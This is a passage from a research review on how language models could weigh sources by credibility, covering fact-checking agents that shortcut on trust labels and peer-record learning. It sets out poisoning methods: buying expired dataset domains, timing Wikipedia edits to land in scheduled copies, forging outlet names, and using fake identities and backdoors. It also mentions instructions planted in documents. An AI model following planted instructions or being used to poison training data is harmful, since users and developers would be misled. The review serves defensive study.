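With five sources, an accuracy of 80% gives a weight of 3, 40% gives 1, and 20% gives 0. One source with 80% accuracy would therefore outvote two with 40%. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also relies on agreement, treating a document as more credible if its meaning fits with that of other credible documents. Both methods are vulnerable to sources that copy one another.

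Two systems rate documents more directly. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's match score by a rating for its type of source. A blog with a match score of 0.9 and a rating of 0.3 would get a final score of 0.27, ranking it below a health agency's page with a match score of 0.6 and a rating of 0.9, which would get 0.54. The tests assume that a document's metadata reveals whether it comes from a poor type of source. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), a program scores each document's credibility from 0 to 10. The researchers added three false documents to each question, all supporting the same wrong answer. They also ran the system with Wikipedia scored at 10 and the false documents at 1 to see how well it could do with perfect scoring.

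Reordering documents doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't affect what the model learns from later training. Pan and colleagues did change the parameters, but tested only how the models used documents in the prompt.

### When a label replaces the evidence

A model that has learned to follow trust labels may start to ignore the documents' content. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested this on fact-checking models in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. Each model read a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its web domain and a trust label such as HIGH or LOW. It then decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and stated its confidence and whether it needed to search for more evidence.

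The researchers then swapped the HIGH and LOW labels and left every text and domain unchanged. They wanted the labels to affect the model's confidence and its requests for more evidence, but not its verdict. Confidence and search requests moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the Qwen3 models also changed their verdict in 4 to 23% of the cases where they were at least 70% confident before or after the swap. Veri-R1, an existing fact-checker trained by reinforcement learning, changed its verdict in 16 to 50% of such cases.

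In one case, two figures from the US immigration agency ICE, 5,396 and 5,872, supported the claim that it had removed thousands of gang members. With HIGH labels, the model classified them as supporting the claim, with 95% confidence. With LOW labels, it classified the same figures as insufficient evidence. In another case, raising the label on a Facebook page changed the verdict from "supports" to "refutes", with 95% confidence both times.

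Reinforcement learning can teach a model to rely on labels even if the reward isn't based on them. Su and colleagues trained their models on 311 claims and rewarded correct verdicts. The evidence happened to refute every training claim with a LOW source, so a model could have answered "refutes" whenever it saw LOW and been right about all of those claims without reading the evidence. A one-word label is also easier to use than several passages of text, and relying on it earns the same reward as reading carefully if the verdict is the same.

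However, this correlation doesn't fully explain the results. It should have caused more reversals between "supports" and "refutes", but in the 8-billion-parameter model, training reduced these from 4.2% to 2.6%. Switches to or from "insufficient" rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. Training also raised the share of "insufficient" verdicts from 16% to 26%, which may account for part of the increase in switches.

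Su and colleagues tried to break the link between labels and verdicts by including each labelled training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarding the same verdict both times. A further version added a reward for giving the correct verdict on both copies and a penalty for giving different verdicts. The table shows the results on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that they did not use for training.

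| Training | Verdicts changed, 4B model | Accuracy, 4B | Verdicts changed, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | – | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 8.9% | 61.7% | 15.0% | 65.1% |
| With swapped copies | 7.8% | 62.3% | 14.7% | 64.2% |
| With swapped copies and consistency reward | 7.3% | 61.2% | 14.3% | 64.4% |

The fixes lowered accuracy by at most about one point, but they achieved little. In the smaller model, the swapped copies significantly reduced verdict changes in four of six settings. They also reduced the rate of verdict changes from 7.9% to 6.5% when all labels were removed, a change the model had not seen in training. In the larger model, neither fix had a detectable effect. No method significantly reduced reversals.

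Telling the models not to let the labels change their verdicts made the labels change them more often. In the smaller model, after ordinary training, the rate rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. But the same instructions also advised the model not to commit itself when all the evidence came from LOW sources, and nearly all the changes involved the verdict "insufficient".

Labels should arguably affect some verdicts. If two texts give different budgets for an agency and nothing else distinguishes them, swapping the labels should reverse the answer, just as swapping track records should in *What Counts as Evidence?*. It is also reasonable to call the evidence insufficient when every source becomes less reliable, so Su and colleagues report such changes separately. Reversals are harder to defend. About three-quarters of the smaller trained model's reversals occurred when the swap lowered every HIGH label,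 which is a reason to doubt the evidence but not to believe the opposite.

Training on swapped copies could therefore teach a model to ignore labels even when they are its only guide. A better training set might mix two kinds of claims. Some could be settled from the text alone, and their labels would be random. For others, the texts would only contradict each other, and the labels would show which text was more likely to be right.

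### Believing and obeying

Being trustworthy does not give a source the authority to instruct a model. If an otherwise accurate encyclopedia page contains the sentence "email the user's files to this address", the model should ignore that instruction. A user, by contrast, can tell the model what to do but may be wrong about the facts. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) marks each token as coming from the developer, the model itself, the user or an outside document, and trains the model to use outside documents as information without following instructions planted in them. An encyclopedia and an anonymous forum post would get the same mark, so the model would still have to decide which one to believe.

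### Judging peers by their past answers

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains models to form their own opinions of sources, whereas labels give them someone else's. The model takes part in a quiz with several other models, called peers. Its prompt contains a log of earlier questions, usually five, with each peer's answers, then a new question with the peers' answers to it.

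The log doesn't mark which answers were correct, so the model has to check them against its own knowledge, as a child does when an adult calls a ball a cookie. That knowledge doesn't have to cover every question, because peers who are right on the few it does cover can already be told apart from less reliable ones.

The researchers first put two peers' records, a new question and the peers' answers to it in one prompt, and rewarded the model only for answering the new question correctly. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. When the prompt included the peers' reasoning on the new question, this training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, on mathematical problems from 57% to 86%. To test whether the model was using the records, the researchers reversed the peers' roles on the new question, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong. If the model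 had relied on the records, its accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it fell only to 81%. The model had mostly learned to compare the new answers and made little use of the peers' records.

Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task in two. In the first step, the model sees only the log and names the most trustworthy peer, with a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. In the second step, it sees its own conclusion, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the log, and gets a reward for answering correctly. They separated the steps because a model that sees everything at once can guess the most trustworthy peer from the new answers. In a test where the peers gave answers without reasoning, adding the reward for naming the peer to the single-prompt version lowered accuracy on the mathematical problems from 73% to 62%.

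The main tests used four peers. In the harder version, one was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, when the peers gave only their answers. In the last column, the peer with the good record was wrong about the new question.

| Model | No peers | Peers' answers, no log | Two-step method | Two-step method, trusted peer wrong |
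|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

With the two-step method, Qwen3-4B beat the 75.6% scored by a 30-billion-parameter model that saw the peers' answers but no log. The gains were generally smaller when the peers were four ordinary models trying their best. In that version, Qwen3-4B scored 71.1%, compared with 67.8% without the log and 70.0% without peers.

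Some of the improvement came from the procedure rather than training. The researchers trained only the two Qwen models in the table, yet the other three also improved. Qwen3-4B scored 84.4% with the two steps before any training, slightly higher than after training. But training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 70.0% to 83.3%. On GPQA, a set of harder science questions, training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 62.5% to 67.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 35% to 50%. These are rough estimates, because the MMLU-Pro test had 90 questions and the GPQA test only 40.

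After training, the two Qwen models identified the right peer on GPQA only 40 to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, probably because they could correctly answer too few of the questions in the log themselves. The method therefore works least well on subjects where the model can answer few questions, which is where a reliable source would help most.

The last column of the table shows that the models did worse when the trusted peer was wrong, which means they now used the log. But it also means that a peer that has earned a model's trust can mislead it. GPT-5-mini's performance fell less than Gemini 3 Flash's, perhaps because it checked the trusted peer's answer more carefully.

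The method also beat models without a log when there were two or three peers, and with logs of two or eight questions. But Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same benchmarks, and the best peer was equally good at everything. Rewarding a model for naming one trustworthy peer doesn't teach it that a peer can be good at chemistry but poor at history. Models without this training already make some distinctions of this kind. Those in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* gave a forecaster's record little weight when judging spiritual claims. Training with a single best peer might weaken such distinctions.

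The model's assessment of each peer exists only in the prompt and disappears when the quiz ends. Training changes how the model assesses peers. This might affect how much it later learns from different sources, as happened with implicit meta-learning, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

### Choosing which answers to learn from

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses trust to choose which answers a model learns from in training. A strong student model has to learn from a weaker teacher model's answers because nobody has supplied the correct ones. A small network estimates the probability that each of the teacher's answers is right, and the student trains only on those with the highest estimates.

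The network reads the teacher's internal activity at the end of the answer, not the answer itself. This activity can show signs of an error that don't appear in the wording. The network learns to recognise these signs from questions whose correct answers are known. For general knowledge, the researchers trained it on the large multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and then used it on five other multiple-choice benchmarks.

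The table compares students that trained on equal numbers of unselected, trusted and correct answers.

| Task, teacher and student | Teacher | Student before | Unselected answers | Trusted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
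| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo 2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure success by how much of the improvement from correct answers a method recovers:

recovery = (score with the method − score before) / (score with correct answers − score before).

For general knowledge, trusted answers recovered 101% (7.7/7.6). But unselected answers already recovered 87%, so the student gained a lot from a poor teacher without judging which answers to trust. In mathematics, trusted answers recovered 91% and unselected answers 84%.

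In the first chess experiment, training on trusted answers worked even better than training on correct ones. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. The choice of puzzles therefore explains most of the advantage over ordinary training on correct answers. The network tended to select easier puzzles, but a random selection of equally easy puzzles did not help this student, so difficulty alone does not explain the advantage.

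The network rates each answer separately instead of giving a whole source a single rating. The Qwen3 teacher solved only 7% of the chess puzzles, but about 95% of its selected answers were correct.

The skill carries over to new questions of the same form, but barely to a different kind of task. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the network trained on MMLU scored the right one higher 92% of the time on the other multiple-choice benchmarks. A network trained on chess did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer therefore needs a related task with known answers. In chess, training on 1,000 labelled examples gave 84% accuracy, and training on 50,000 gave 96%.

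The method also needs access to the source's internal activity, which a web page doesn't have. It changes what the student absorbs, but the student doesn't learn which sources to trust. The network makes that decision beforehand, as a quality filter does, and the student learns from any wrong answer that gets through.

To test whether a model can use trained judgement when it learns, researchers could train one of two identical copies of a model with Zhou and colleagues' method. They would then fine-tune both copies on the same new statements, each accompanied by a log of its source's earlier answers, and later ask about the statements without the logs. If the training had affected learning, the answers of the copy trained with the method would reflect fewer of the statements from sources with poor records than the other copy's answers would.

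## How could an attacker exploit a model that trusts some sources more?

If language models learned more from sources with good track records, attackers would try to build such a record or exploit someone else's. Designers of online markets and file-sharing networks have faced this problem for more than twenty years, because their users also have to decide which strangers to trust. Much of the evidence about these attacks comes from their work, since few developers have yet built language models that deliberately weigh sources in training.

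### Building a record and spending it

A news site could report accurately for two years and then publish one lie about an agency's budget. The lie may do far more harm than the accurate reports did good. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) gives the example of a network whose members store each other's backup files. A dishonest member can store files at first and later delete them, which harms the owner much more than the storage helped.

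One reply is to make credit slow to gain and quick to lose. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, calculate trust as

trust = αR + βH + γ(R − H),

where R is the source's recent accuracy and H is its average accuracy over a longer period. The weight γ is small when the source is improving and large when it is getting worse. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.8, and γ is 0.05 for an improvement and 1 for a decline. If a source's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, its trust score drops from 1 to 0.4. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, the score at first rises only from 0.5 to 0.63. In simulations, this approach coped better than existing reputation systems with participants who alternated between good and bad behaviour.

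A site loses trust only after someone notices its lie, and by then a model may have learned it. If nobody checks the lie, the site keeps its trust. When trust falls quickly, attackers can also hurt an honest site, for instance by planting false comments on its pages to worsen its record.

A liar who has lost credit can also drop the old name and return under a new one, which researchers call whitewashing. Prost (2026) argues in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* that harsher penalties make this more tempting. Such penalties therefore work only if new identities cost something and start with less credit than damaged ones. A new web domain costs very little, so preventing whitewashing would depend mostly on the low starting credit.

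### Credit earned on another subject

Limiting trust to a subject seems to help, because a site that had earned trust by reporting football results accurately would get none for its claims about public finance. But most sources have short records on any one subject, which is a reason to also use some evidence from related subjects.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, show how an attacker can exploit a system that trusts some sources more than others. They used published results from 14 AI agents on tasks in seven apps to simulate a program that gives each task to the agent with the best estimated record. When the program estimated an agent's skill at phone tasks, it also counted related tasks, such as note-taking, at a tenth of the weight.

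Suppose an honest agent succeeded in 70% of 24 phone tasks and 80% of 24 note-taking tasks. If each note-taking task has a weight of 0.1, the agent's estimate for phone tasks is (16.8 + 0.1 × 19.2)/(24 + 0.1 × 24), or about 71%. An attacker that has completed one note-taking task and never tried a phone task gets (0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1), or 100%. The weight cancels out, so neither lowering it nor limiting the number of note-taking tasks helps. In the simulation, a single fabricated note-taking task was enough for the attacker to win the phone tasks. The gap in real ability between the chosen agents and the best available ones rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1.

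Only one of the four defences that Xia and Wang tried worked. It gave an agent no credit from other subjects unless the agent had a direct record on the subject in question. An attacker could get that record by failing one phone task on purpose, but then needed 64 successful note-taking tasks to win. Requiring two direct tasks would presumably be stronger, since 64 successes did not make up for two failures.

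Part of the weakness comes from treating one success as a perfect record. The Beta calculation, which starts from 50%, would give the attacker a score of about 52% after one note-taking task and 77% after 24. The attack would then take more work but could still succeed. The simulation also relied on tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and a program can't do that for most claims on the web.

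### Borrowing a trusted name

An attacker can avoid the work of building a record by taking over a name that already has one. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of containing the images. Developers download the images later, and by then some of the domains have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put different images there. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images. In a test on a private copy, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

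The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. After their warning, six of the datasets added hashes of the images, and the most popular download program added an option to check them. But three datasets published later came without hashes. Checking hashes also discards many good images. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hash, presumably because most of the others had been changed in harmless ways, such as resizing.

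A hash protects only content that somebody has already recorded. If a respected news site's domain changes hands, the new owner's articles will still appear under the old name. A developer could look up when a domain last changed owner and restart its record from that date. Carlini and colleagues used ownership records to search for past attacks, but did not test them as a defence.

Trusted sites that anyone can edit are also vulnerable. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes at scheduled times. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the copying program would reach a given article. They estimated that well-timed edits could have got into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, ignoring obstacles such as bans on suspicious accounts. They notified Wikipedia and suggested copying articles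 in random order, or waiting before finalising each copy so that trusted editors could remove bad changes. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits removed in time from 50% to 90%.

Waiting does not help against edits that follow Wikipedia's rules. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits in which volunteers openly added sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia. They fine-tuned a small model on passages from these edits and an equal number of random Wikipedia passages. In each of five runs, the ten passages that most influenced the model's predictions about animal welfare all came from the volunteers. This is unsurprising because the random passages were about other subjects, and the study did not measure what a chatbot would tell its users. But it illustrates how trusting a site means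 trusting everyone who edits it, including those who change an article's emphasis without writing anything false.

An attacker may be able to make a forged article seem credible just by putting a trusted outlet's name on it. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested seven models that can read both images and text. They changed the outlet's name at the top of screenshots of news articles and asked the models whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. For the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds of "yes" against "no" were equivalent to a 99.8% probability of "yes" when the articles were labeled *The New York Times*, and 1% when the same articles were labeled *National Enquirer*.

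The researchers also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one with named sources and the other with anonymous sources and sensational language. The table shows the main model's average odds of "yes", converted to probabilities.

| Outlet | Named sources | Anonymous sources, sensational language |
|---|---|---|
| Four highly rated outlets | 99% | 83% |
| Four poorly rated outlets | 27% | 1% |

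The outlet had about 1.8 times as much effect as the sourcing, and it also had more effect in four of the other six models. In the main model, a web address alone had a similar effect, but an author's name or a quoted authority had almost none.

The question was about the source, so the outlet's name should have mattered a great deal, and the model's ranking of the eight outlets largely agreed with professional ratings. But an attacker can exploit this trust, because anyone can copy a name or logo into an image. Telling the model to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced its effect by 89%, but this discards a useful clue. Checking a publisher's digital signature would be a better defence against forged names, though Liao and Cao did not test it.

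### Manufacturing agreement

One person can also pose as many people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that such attacks are always possible under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities.

If one person writes 20 websites that all make the same claim, and each site is right 60% of the time, a reader who took the sites to be independent would raise the claim's probability from 1% to 97%. The reader should raise it only to 1.5%, because the 20 sites amount to one source.

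Fake agreement is already common in some places. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a public registry of ratings for AI agents. On the Ethereum blockchain, 81% of the valid agents that offered a service had received ratings that appeared to come from fake identities. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the suspicious ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. An attacker may not need a majority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a debate among AI agents in which a minority controlled by an attacker argued so confidently that the others moved towards its answer.

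Prost cites a proof that no reputation system can be immune to fake identities if it treats all participants alike, so counting names more carefully cannot solve the problem. A system has to start from some participants it already trusts and consider how others are connected to them. Prost also gives more weight to endorsements from outside a source's own community, because fake accounts in a ring mostly endorse each other.

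Prost's design for a network of scientific papers ranks each author by the lowest of several scores. If an author's scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, raising the 0.9 to 1 would increase the average but leave the lowest score at 0.3. In a simplified model, Prost proves that an attacker can gain at most the difference between the highest and lowest scores, here 0.6, unless some combination of tricks raises every score by more than it costs.

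In simulations, fake identities, groups that endorsed one another and floods of machine-written papers lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. The defenses that lowered their rank also made honest authors' ranks match the quality of their work less closely. A language model could apply the same idea by accepting a surprising claim only if the source's record, independent agreement and the claim's plausibility all supported it.

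### Making a lie plausible

An attacker can choose claims that a model has little reason to doubt. A false budget of 9.5 billion dollars is easier to believe than one of 9.5 trillion, and in the experiments with synthetic documents, models believed plausible falsehoods more strongly than implausible ones. An attacker can also invent named sources and write in sober language. In Liao and Cao's test, these features multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 25, although the facts were the same.

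Data filters rarely catch such text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that published poisoning attacks passed filters about as often as comparable clean text. A standard filter passed 93.6% of one collection of sabotaged computer code, although 66.5% of the audited samples had defects.

A model with web search could better check an article by looking up the sources it cites and seeing whether they support its claims.

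### Subjects that nobody else writes about

If an attacker invents a company, or writes about a village no other website mentions, the model has no other reports to compare and no existing knowledge to draw on. The only evidence is then the source's record on other subjects.

Suppose a model gives a claim even odds of being true, then reads it in the only source that covers the subject. Honest sources are right 90% of the time, while a planted source would assert the claim whether or not it was true. If 5% of such lone sources are planted, the claim is 86% likely to be true. If half are planted, it is 63% likely. The model cannot learn from its training text whether the planted share is closer to 5% or to half, because no other document exposes the planted sources.

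Xia and Wang's successful defence would give such a source no credit until it had a direct record on the subject. This would stop the attacker, but it would also exclude a new local newspaper that is the only one to cover its town council. As a milder response, the model could name the source in its answer and look for confirmation when it can search the web.

Backdoors are even harder to defend against. They have no rival documents and may not need false claims, so a site could plant one without damaging its record. Trusting the site might even help the attack if it made the model learn more from each of the site's documents. The remaining option is to limit how much any one source can influence the model, however good its record, as the voting methods do for fine-tuning data.

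### The cost to honest sources

Rules that make it harder for attackers to gain trust also make it harder for honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that people can still cooperate when new names are easy to get, if newcomers accept poor treatment at first. Under the Beta calculation, a new site with 5 correct reports out of 5 has an estimated accuracy of 86%, while an old site with 90 correct out of 100 has 89%. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) points out that a high starting score can let in malicious newcomers, while a low one treats trustworthy newcomers as threats.

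Prost describes Friedman and Resnick's alternative of giving people free pseudonyms that they cannot replace. Someone would still have to ensure that each person got only one.

Recording uncertainty separately from accuracy would also be fairer to new sources. In a formula that Prost uses, a source with r correct reports and s wrong ones has an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2). This is 1 for a source with no record and 0.02 for one that has been right 49 times out of 98. Both have an estimated accuracy of 50%. A model already has good reason to give the second source's claims little weight, but it should look for a second opinion on the new source's claims.

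Prost acknowledges that small communities are at a disadvantage when outside endorsements count for more. A newspaper in a minority language may have few outside readers to endorse it. Readers of smaller languages may also be more exposed to attacks. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 22 of 35 non-English editions of Wikipedia were easier to poison than the English one, with up to 25.3% of articles at risk. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English datasets do.

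Developers could use outside ratings for sources with short records, but people disagree about these too. Liao and Cao used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and describe them as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A model trained on such ratings would also learn the raters' mistakes, and a little-known outlet would have few other endorsements to outweigh a bad score.
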